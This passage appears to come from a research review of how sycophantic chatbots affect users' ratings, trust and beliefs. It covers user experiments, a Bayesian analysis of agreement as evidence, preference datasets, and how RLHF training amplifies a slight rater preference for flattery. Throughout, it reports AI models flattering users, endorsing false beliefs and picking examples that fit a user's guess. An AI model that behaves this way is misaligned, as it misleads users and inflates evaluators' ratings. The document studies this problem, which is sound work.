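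HKUST (2016) describes later experiments in which people who watched someone else receive praise felt envious and came to dislike the flatterer, even when the praise seemed sincere. These were again quick reactions rather than considered opinions. In studies by Rogers and colleagues, with 4,612 participants in total, observers often thought that leaders who did favours for flatterers were naive. An evaluator who knows that colleagues will read her conversation may therefore have a reason to rate a flattering model less generously, though those studies concerned human flatterers.

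Users may be slower to suspect an AI system than a salesperson, because the AI has no obvious commission to earn. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an explicit warning. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being, a notice saying only that the chatbot was AI, or no banner.

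Both sycophancy warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective (d between −0.11 and −0.18). They did not reliably change how much people thought they were in the right. The estimated reductions were 0.08 and 0.09, but the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to about 0.2. People also felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings. An evaluator who notices flattery might therefore give the system a lower score but still keep the opinion it encouraged.

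### Agreement as evidence

A model's agreement can affect an evaluator even if she isn't vain, grateful or fond of the system. A competent colleague's agreement is usually a good reason for her to be more confident, and she may reasonably treat a model's agreement the same way. She goes wrong when she misjudges how readily the model agrees.

Suppose she is 70% sure that an output is safe and tells the model so, and it agrees. She thinks the model agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

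P(safe | model agrees) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5%.

Now suppose the model really agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 90% of the time when she is wrong. The correct calculation is

P(safe | model agrees) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 71%.

How much she can learn from the model's agreement depends on the ratio between the two rates of agreement. She believes the model is three times as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, but it is only about 1.06 times as likely. A model that agrees with nearly every correct opinion still gives her almost no information if it also agrees with nearly every wrong one. The strongly sycophantic version of GPT-5.4-mini usually cleared both sides of the same quarrel, so a person who hears only that it has cleared them learns very little.

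If the evaluator judges many outputs like this one to be safe and 70% of them are, the model will agree with her about 94% of the time. She will be 87.5% sure that each output it agrees about is safe, but about 29% of those outputs will be unsafe. Asking again makes her more overconfident. If the model agrees three times and she treats each reply as independent evidence, she will become about 98% sure. Given the model's real rates of agreement, she should be only about 73% sure, and less than that if its later replies simply repeat the first.

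She would learn more from disagreement than from agreement. Disagreement should lower her confidence from 70% to about 54% at the real rates, but she would drop to 25% because of the rates she believes in. She therefore overreacts to both agreement and disagreement, but because the model nearly always agrees, her confidence rises on average.

Agreement also makes the model look more competent. Suppose a rater thinks the model is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). If she is 70% sure of her own opinion and assumes the model reached its answer independently, its agreement raises the probability that it is good from 50% to about 56%. If she is 95% sure, the probability rises to about 61%.

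If this explanation is right, agreement should raise ratings most among evaluators who are confident of their own view, and a curt "yes" should raise them as much as a warm one. The effect should also shrink once an evaluator knows how often the model agrees with wrong answers. Complimenting an evaluator on her careful reading should make no difference unless she takes it as evidence that her judgment is good.

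### Examples that fit the user's guess

A system can also mislead someone with true information by selecting what fits their existing beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how this would affect a person who reasons perfectly but doesn't know the information was selected this way.

The person starts with some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). They choose one hypothesis, h\*, with those probabilities, and tell it to a chatbot, which replies with a new example, d₁. They then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule:

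p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the chatbot ignores the guess and draws its examples from the world, the hypothesis that best predicts the world gains ground with each example. If the true hypothesis is among those the person is considering, its probability eventually approaches 1.

A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples that would be typical if h\* were true. Batista and Griffiths averaged the person's new beliefs over all the guesses they might make and all the examples they might then receive, and found that

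E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

On average, the person's beliefs don't change, because the chatbot produces each example exactly as often as the person's current beliefs lead them to expect. The examples therefore add no outside information.

Each individual nevertheless becomes more certain. Suppose many people think hypothesis A is 70% likely and hypothesis B 30% likely, so that 70% of them guess A and the rest guess B. After each person sees many examples chosen to fit their guess, about 70% will be nearly certain of A and about 30% nearly certain of B, regardless of which is true. Their only mistake is assuming that the examples were a fair sample.

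Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers.

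The chatbot's instructions differed between groups. If someone guessed "increases by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might give 8-10-12, while one instructed to disconfirm it might give 2-8-14. Both sets fit the true rule. Another group received random sets of even numbers from a fixed list, and another used the default chatbot, which had no instructions about which examples to choose.

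| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To disconfirm the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who received random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. The default chatbot had similar effects to the one instructed to confirm, in that few people found the rule and their confidence rose slightly. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but not told how to choose examples. In that group, 11.8% found the rule. People who used the default chatbot found it no more often, even though that chatbot had no instruction to flatter.

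Some of the comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. Discovery rates with confirming and disconfirming examples did not differ reliably. Batista and Griffiths also called the default and confirming chatbots equivalent if their discovery rates were within 11.9 percentage points, a generous margin when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%. The changes in confidence are more convincing. In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, but these dropouts are too few to explain a gap of about 62 points between the random and default groups.

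The puzzle took most people only a few minutes, little depended on it, and they did not rate the chatbot. It therefore shows how selected examples can affect a person's beliefs, but not how much they change an approval rating. Selected examples could easily have the same effect during a review. If the transport office's reviewer says the before-and-after comparison looks sound and asks about similar studies, the system might describe three other ticketing schemes where such a comparison gave the right answer. All three descriptions could be accurate without mentioning winter.

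## How much flattery changes ratings and trust

Several research groups have collected ratings from thousands of people, usually by giving some of them a more agreeable chatbot than the rest got and asking everyone how good, satisfying or trustworthy theirs was.

The results depend heavily on what the agreeable chatbot is compared with. People rate it higher than one that criticises them, but they don't seem to rate it higher than an ordinary chatbot, which already agrees with them a good deal. Open flattery can also make people trust a chatbot less.

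### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues measured ratings in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the live experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict, such as one in which they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They were randomly assigned to one of two versions of the model. One version was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The comparison version, according to the preprint, was told to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

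Participants then rated the quality of the replies and how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions. They also rated two kinds of trust. Performance trust combines ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the model seemed. Moral trust combines ratings of qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill. The table shows how much higher the agreeable version scored.

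| Rating | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies (1–7) | 0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 | 9% |
| Performance trust (0–7) | 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 8% |
| Moral trust (0–7) | 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 | 9% |
| Likelihood of using it again (1–7) | 0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 | 13% |

If 0.46 points is 9% of the critical version's average quality rating, that rating must have been about 5 out of 7. People evidently didn't think the critical version's replies were bad, even though it had instructions to find their behaviour unacceptable.

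If the two groups were about the same size, the confidence interval implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The effect on quality is then about 0.33 in units of d, and the other three effects are between 0.27 and 0.31. All four are very close to Gordon's average of 0.31 for flattery between people. If the transport office's reviewer reacted the same way, the score she gives on a scale from 1 to 7 would rise by about half a point.

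The conversations changed people's ratings of the model modestly and their view of the conflict much more. Participants who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7, a d of about 0.6 by the same calculation.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined being the person blamed by the Reddit community in one of four disputes. They read a single reply that either cleared them or blamed them. The reply that cleared them got quality ratings 9% higher in one experiment, with 804 people, and 15% higher in the other, with 801. The 801-person experiment appears in the published article but not in the preprint. Across the live experiment and the 804-person one, performance trust rose by 6 to 8%, moral trust by 6 to 9%, and the likelihood of returning by 13%.

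In the 801-person experiment, Cheng and colleagues also told half of the participants that a human had written the reply, although an AI had written every reply. Participants rated the supposedly human replies higher on every measure, by 0.64 points for quality and 1.09 for moral trust. Distrust of AI in general lowered the scores of replies labeled as AI, but those replies changed participants' views of the dispute about as much as the supposedly human ones.

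All of these figures compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral version because readers often took replies meant to be neutral as quiet approval. They also checked that the agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the critical version was the unusual one. The 9% is therefore a better estimate of what a model would lose by condemning its users than of what an ordinary model would gain by flattering them more.

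*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people talked to chatbots about four political topics. Participants consistently preferred chatbots that validated their beliefs to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the validating chatbots more often.

Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed conversations with the agreeable chatbots more because of the validation, but became more certain and more extreme because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. If the same holds for a review, removing the compliments from a system's replies could lower its approval rating without making the reviewer's conclusions any more reliable. For example, reading about the three ticketing schemes in which a before-and-after comparison happened to work would still make her surer of the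 method, even without the compliments.

### An objective model and an ordinary one

Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary model with a more objective one, neither of which was instructed to disapprove of anyone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each discussion lasted up to seven turns. Participants rated the model's respectfulness, their satisfaction and their trust on five-point scales.

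The objective version, which had been best at keeping its correct answers under pressure, got the worst ratings. Compared with the ordinary model, which had no special instructions, it scored 0.78 points lower for respect (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.03), 0.64 lower for satisfaction (0.39 to 0.90) and 0.52 lower for trust (0.25 to 0.78). Its average satisfaction score was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model.

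Neither sycophantic version scored reliably higher than the ordinary model. The strongly sycophantic version had almost the same respect rating, and its satisfaction rating was about 0.1 points lower. One likely reason is that the ordinary model already agreed with people often. Another is that its average satisfaction and trust ratings were already above 4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a gain of a quarter of a point.

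The objective model was rated 0.64 points lower than the ordinary one, which is 16% of the distance from 1 to 5. The difference in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment was 0.46 points, or about 8% of the distance from 1 to 7. The larger gap is surprising because the objective model was only instructed to judge claims on their merits, while Cheng and colleagues' model was instructed to condemn. Different rating questions may explain part of this.

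Tone may also explain part of the objective version's lower ratings. Naveed and Fain told it to stay respectful, but its ratings dropped most on respect. Their instructions changed both how much the model agreed and its conversational style, so they can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or the way the model did it. If it was mostly the manner, a developer could regain much of the lost approval without making the model less accurate. An experiment could test this by delivering the same disagreement in a warm tone and a cool one.

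Participants also became less confident of their opinion more often with the objective version (13.9% of discussions) than with the ordinary model (3.6%). The overall difference among the four versions fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Losing confidence can be appropriate when someone has weak reasons, but it is probably unpleasant, and people may give lower ratings to a model that causes it.

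All these ratings come from the policy discussions. In a separate study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Naveed and Fain had a language model score each email from 0 to 5 without showing it which version had given the feedback.

Emails improved by an average of 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the ordinary model and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the final emails did not differ reliably. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for the ordinary model. The emails were short and fairly easy, so good criticism may have had little to improve. More importantly, the writing study can't show whether people rated flattering feedback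 on their own work higher, which would be closer to the situation of someone whose review notes a system has just praised.

Neither study tested accuracy and approval in the same conversation. The objective version was more accurate on factual questions and less popular in policy discussions, where there was often no correct answer. Participants were never offered a choice between right and wrong answers, so the results are not evidence that they knowingly preferred wrong ones.

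### Feeling supported and feeling informed

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of agreement by comparing it with a reply that neither agrees nor disagrees. Such a reply is hard to produce because a model without instructions tends to agree. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 391 people seeking personal advice from either a neutral or an affirming AI. For the neutral AI, they had GPT-4o write a reply with no instructions about taking sides, then ran the reply through the model again to remove any remaining validation. They instructed the affirming AI to support the user's views.

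Participants rated the affirming AI much higher for esteem support, which means recognising their strengths and validating them (d = 0.73). They also rated it higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for giving them confidence about what to do next (d = 0.39). For informational support, meaning practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out an effect of up to about 0.27, but even that would be well below the effect on esteem support.

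These people apparently distinguished comfort from information when a questionnaire had a separate question for each. This is roughly what one would expect if flattery raises scores mainly by making people like the model more. The gaps in the policy discussions also fit this explanation, since the largest was in respect, followed by satisfaction and then trust. Cheng and colleagues' participants did rate the agreeable model as more capable, but they were in effect comparing it with a critical one. Someone who believes they behaved well in a personal conflict also has reason to think that a model that blames them is mistaken.

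The higher ratings lasted over repeated use, at least in conversations about personal problems. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, in which those who used an AI had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging version. People with the affirming AI consistently felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful than the other two groups did. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

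In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, in random order and without descriptive labels, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to pick "understood me best" as a reason than people who chose either alternative, but no more likely to pick "most useful advice". Those who preferred the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

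Asking people which AI they want to keep talking to is therefore a poor substitute for asking which AI did the better work. The same person could answer the two questions differently. Almost half of the participants chose something other than the affirming AI, so a preference for affirmation is common but far from universal.

### More agreement than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want more agreement than they already get. Each of the 1,510 participants did ten of thirty tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money, or deciding how much of three dollars to send to a stranger. In each task, participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then made their decision either immediately or after talking with a chatbot for up to four minutes.

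The ordinary chatbot resembled consumer products such as ChatGPT, and the more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. On average, both mostly raised considerations that supported the participant's side, at 62% for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the more sycophantic one, which was also more flattering in every task.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's usefulness and their enjoyment from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one in a future task, knowing that this choice would take effect for 1% of participants. The extra sycophancy slightly lowered the ratings, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. It also lowered the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, although the evidence for that drop is weak.

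These differences are too small for anyone to notice in practice. But with about 10,000 conversations the estimates are precise, and for usefulness they range from a loss of 0.10 points to a loss of 0.03. That rules out any real gain from the extra sycophancy in these tasks, which was not possible with the smaller policy study. The choice of model made a larger difference, with GPT-5.2 conversations scoring 0.18 points higher for usefulness than those with the older GPT-4o.

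The participants' decisions suggest a reason. Compared with no conversation, talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations and reduced errors in tasks with a correct answer by 0.12. Although it was biased, it seems to have changed some minds by mentioning things people had overlooked. The more sycophantic version had no reliable effect on the gap. It used more of a short conversation to repeat what the participant already thought, so it probably offered less new information.

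Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this doesn't mean people dislike sycophancy. Their ordinary chatbot was already agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks, and companies may have adjusted their models to the amount that users like best. The experiment didn't test a chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual, so it can't show how reducing sycophancy would affect ratings.

### When flattery lowers trust

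An early experiment found a much larger loss of trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half had access to the standard ChatGPT of the time, and half to a custom version designed to agree with whatever answer they had given. They had to use the chatbot for one question and could choose whether to use it for the other two. Carro measured trust by whether people used the chatbot and followed its answer.

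Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 did so throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version. People's stated trust also fell after using the agreeable version and rose after using the standard one. It fell even among people who didn't later learn the correct answers, so finding out that the chatbot had been wrong can't be the whole explanation.

The custom version agreed with users far more than a normal chatbot would, and the 2024 models are now outdated. The experiment still shows a situation in which agreement is worthless to the user, since someone who is guessing about Napoleon wants an answer and isn't helped by hearing the guess repeated. The result also fits the idea that people treat agreement as evidence, which predicts that a chatbot gains little by agreeing with people who are unsure of their own answer.

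Compliments can also spoil the effect of agreement. Sun had people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two adapted their position to the user's, and two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot complimented users, for example by calling a worry about safety "a very thoughtful concern", and the other kept a neutral, factual tone.

When the chatbot's tone was neutral, users trusted it more and found it more authentic if it changed its position to match theirs than if it stayed balanced. When it also complimented them, adapting to their opinion made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. However, compliments also made the chatbot feel more like a social partner, which tended to increase trust. Sun suggests that people accept a single friendly signal as sincere but start to suspect a strategy when several appear together.

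This experiment is small for such a complicated pattern, with about 56 people per chatbot and only one topic. Cheng and colleagues found a partial parallel in their experiment with 804 people, which also varied whether the reply sounded like a warm friend or a machine. Clearing the participant of blame increased moral trust by about 0.57 points less when the reply was warm. The confidence interval only just excluded zero, and they found no reliable interaction of this kind for quality, performance trust or the wish to return. Moral trust includes ratings of whether the model is genuine and truthful, so suspicion of a flatterer would be most likely to appear there.

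Rehani and colleagues found an even clearer division while developing the Social Sycophancy Scale. The table shows how readers' scores for a chatbot on the scale's three factors correlated with their ratings of its more general qualities. The second sample's figure comes before the third's.

| Rating of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
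| Quality of information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Intention to use | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |

Readers had a poor impression of chatbots that seemed ingratiating and a good impression of those that seemed enthusiastic, while agreement made almost no difference. The pattern was nearly the same in both samples. But these are correlations between the same reader's opinions, so they don't prove that ingratiating behavior lowers trust. A reader who distrusts a chatbot for another reason may be quicker to call its politeness flattery.

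### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement among the results arises because studies compared the more agreeable model with different alternatives. The table lists the main results by alternative, starting with the most critical.

| Experiment | More agreeable model | Alternative | Difference in ratings or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Justifies the user's actions | Condemns them | Quality +0.46 (1–7) |
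| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Ordinary | Objective | Satisfaction +0.64, trust +0.52 (1–5) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, single conversations | Affirming | Neutral | Esteem support d = 0.73, information d = 0.07 |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Strongly sycophantic | Ordinary | No reliable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | Ordinary | Usefulness −0.07 (1–5) |
| *Flattering to Deceive* | Always agrees | Ordinary | Used and followed by 58%, compared with 94% |

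The more agreeable model does better in the first three rows and no better, and sometimes worse, in the last three. One simple explanation is that ratings rise with agreement up to about the level of an ordinary chatbot, then level off, and fall once the agreement becomes blatant or useless. Naveed and Fain tested part of this in one experiment. Their four versions ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic, and all the improvement came in the first step away from objective. None of these experiments covered the whole range from condemnation to blatant flattery with the same task and rating questions, so the shape of the curve is still partly a guess.

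On this account, the effect of flattery in a real evaluation depends on which models are compared. If a developer compares two ordinary chatbots that differ slightly in how much they flatter, the more flattering one may not score higher. But a model that has learned to contradict people when they are wrong could easily score lower than a less accurate one.

Sun tested the difference between open praise and quiet agreement more directly, by randomly assigning people to every combination of the two. The result agrees with the impressions of Rehani and colleagues' readers and, for moral trust, with Cheng and colleagues' comparison of warm and machine-like replies. It also suggests that quiet agreement is the greater risk for ratings. A system that tells the transport office's reviewer "Yes, the comparison is fair" may gain more credibility than one that also praises her careful reading. A developer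 who removed only the praise might even make the remaining agreement more convincing. However, Sun's result should be repeated with more people and on other topics before anyone relies on it.

It is much less certain whether recipients of flattery respond differently from onlookers. Rehani and colleagues' flattering chatbots scored far higher on the sycophancy scale than their challenging ones, but total scores on the scale were almost unrelated to trust (correlations of −0.08 and −0.11). Onlookers therefore probably trusted the two kinds of chatbot about equally, whereas people in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment had more trust in the chatbot that took their side. Vonk's account of flattery between people would predict this difference. But it could also arise because Rehani and colleagues' challenging chatbots only challenged the user's view and did not have to condemn anyone's behaviour.

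In Cheng and colleagues' Reddit experiments, participants only imagined that they were the people in the disputes, yet their ratings still rose by 9% and 15%. Flattery may therefore raise ratings even when raters are only taking someone else's point of view. A proper test would have the user and an onlooker rate the same conversation on the same form, but none of these experiments did that.

A personal stake could also explain much of the difference between these results, but again no experiment varied it while keeping everything else the same. Agreement raised ratings most clearly when people were discussing their own conflicts, worries and political convictions, but not when they were estimating taxes or trying to remember a date. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend wants to have been right, while someone working out a tax bill mainly wants the correct figure and may earn a bonus for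 it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared moral with non-moral tasks and objective with subjective ones and found no reliable differences, but they measured how the ordinary chatbot changed decisions, not how people rated it. They also expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions closer to a person's identity.

An appointed evaluator doesn't fit neatly into either group. The reviewer at the transport office isn't trying to win an argument, and in principle she wants to know whether the ticketing scheme worked, much as the participants in the tax task wanted the right number. If that is all she wants, a reply that repeats her opinion should do little to raise the score she gives it. But once she has typed that the method looks sound, she has a judgment to defend, and she has much more to defend if she helped design the scheme. Two reviewers with the same checklist could therefore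 react quite differently to the same compliment.

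## What collected ratings reward and what training does with them

Developers train chatbots on large collections of recorded choices and clicks rather than on controlled experiments, so the answers differ in many ways besides agreement. Whether a chatbot still flatters users after training depends on how consistently those ratings favour flattery and how strongly training reinforces even a slight preference for it.

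### Preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the collection in which crowdworkers imagined that they had written the request. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well they matched the user's beliefs. Using these features, the researchers fitted a statistical model that correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices in unseen pairs.

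Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also tended to choose truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. But the measure of agreement was the same whether the user was right or wrong, so part of the apparent preference for agreement could have been a preference for correct answers.

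Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two by judging the user's claim as well as the reply. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three collections and kept those where the user made a claim. The margin in the table is the share of pairs where people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share where they chose the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
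|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Margin, inappropriate agreement only | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

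These results weaken the claim that raters generally reward flattery. Ties were the most common outcome in all three collections, so agreeableness often can't have decided the choice. The margins were fairly large where the user was right about a fact, but someone who prefers "yes" to "no" in that case is choosing the better answer. The Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against telling users that their mistaken moral views were correct, which is evidence against the idea that people everywhere like to hear this.

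The +23.4 for Chatbot Arena is the most worrying figure in the table, but it may be imprecise. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. If this category had only slightly more than 100, chance alone could have moved the margin by about 13 points in either direction.

The margins for inappropriate agreement are small partly because the two answers seldom differed in it. In HH-RLHF, only one of the two answers agreed inappropriately in about 15% of pairs, and people chose that answer 58% of the time. In such pairs, people chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. These percentages matter more for training than the margins do, because a reward model can learn about inappropriate agreement only from pairs that differ in it. But they don't isolate the effect of agreement, because the agreeing answer may also have been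 clearer or more detailed.

Users who seemed open to disagreement had a weaker preference for agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favor of the more agreeable answer to valid claims was 21.8 points when the user's message showed little openness and 13.4 when it showed a lot. When open users made invalid claims, the margin was −3.5, meaning they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

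The three collections also gave raters different tasks. Chatbot Arena voters chose the answer they personally liked, while Community Alignment sampled people across countries to study diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may therefore have judged answers with values more explicitly in mind. The collections also contain different kinds of questions, so the comparison can't show how much the instructions mattered.

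Raters may reward some kinds of sycophancy more than others. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The chosen answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, a form of sycophancy closer to agreeing with a mistaken premise.

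Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate agreeableness by making pairs of answers that differed in little else. They started with 100 questions that revealed the user's opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to validate that opinion without overdoing it, then rewrote it again without the validation. Three people judged each pair.

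The raters chose the more agreeable version about half the time, so on average validation did not make a version more likely to be chosen. They scored 74% on the researchers' measure of agreement among raters, and three people choosing at random would score about 75%. Perhaps few of them cared about the validation, or some liked it as much as others disliked it. None of them had asked the question, so the opinion being validated was someone else's.

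Three AI models that judged the same kind of pairs chose the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers often use such models as cheap substitutes for human raters. A developer who replaced people with AI judges to avoid human vanity could therefore reward agreement more.

### Ratings from live conversations

Ratings in a live product come from the chatbot's own users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to let Claude make moral judgments and personal decisions for them. In some, the model confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. An automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations found severe cases of false belief, the most common severe problem, in fewer than one in a thousand.

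The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, delegated moral judgments or delegated decisions all got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. When users had acted on the model's words in ways that went against their own values, the share was well below average, and these users often expressed regret. Users who hold a false belief think it is true, so they don't see a harm to mark the model down for.

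This is weaker evidence about flattery than it may seem. The analysis covered much more than sycophancy. A user who asks for a ready-made message to an ex-partner may be pleased because the message is good. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

A reward model does not necessarily reproduce the preferences in users' raw clicks. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best answer from larger and larger samples. The rate of problematic answers changed little as the samples grew. Users had seemed to favour such answers, but the reward model showed little preference for or against them.

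### How training amplifies a small preference

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in a model's behaviour. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r, its reward, and assumes that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

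Suppose many reviewers at offices like the transport office compare a flattering reply with a plain one, and 55% choose the flattering one. The formula then gives the flattering reply a reward advantage of 0.2. This is a net advantage, which already reflects every other difference between the replies, including any loss from being wrong. The 55% in Chatbot Arena would imply roughly the same advantage for inappropriate agreement.

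The developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training limits that movement. With a smaller β, training optimizes harder for reward.

If flattering replies start at 10% of outputs and all have the same 0.2 advantage, training with β = 0.1 multiplies their weight by exp(2), or about 7.4. Their new share is

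(0.1 × 7.4) / (0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9) ≈ 45%.

With β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 55 and the share rises to 86%, while with β = 1 the share would reach only 12%. The outcome depends mostly on how hard the developer optimizes, since the raters are the same in all three cases, with 45% of them preferring the plain reply.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this kind of training, and they write β as the inverse of the β used here.) Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the rate of endorsement is then

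Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where the covariance in the numerator measures whether endorsement and high reward tend to occur together in the original model's answers, and E is the average over those answers. In the example with β = 0.1, the covariance is 0.575 and the average is 1.64, which gives the rise of 35 percentage points from 10% to 45%.

The formula also implies that training cannot amplify sycophancy if the original model never endorses a false belief, because g is then always 0 and so is the covariance. The effect is therefore likely to be strongest on questions where the model endorses the false belief in some answers but not in others. If raters reliably favour corrections, the covariance is negative and the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

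Training may increase flattery even if raters punish its blatant forms. Suppose 90% of flattering replies are mild and win 60% of comparisons with plain replies, while the other 10% are blatant and win only 2%. The blatant replies lose so heavily that the average reward for flattery falls slightly below that for plain replies. But with β = 0.1, training would still raise flattery from 10% of outputs to about 85%, nearly all of it mild.

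Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger samples made agreement with the error more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

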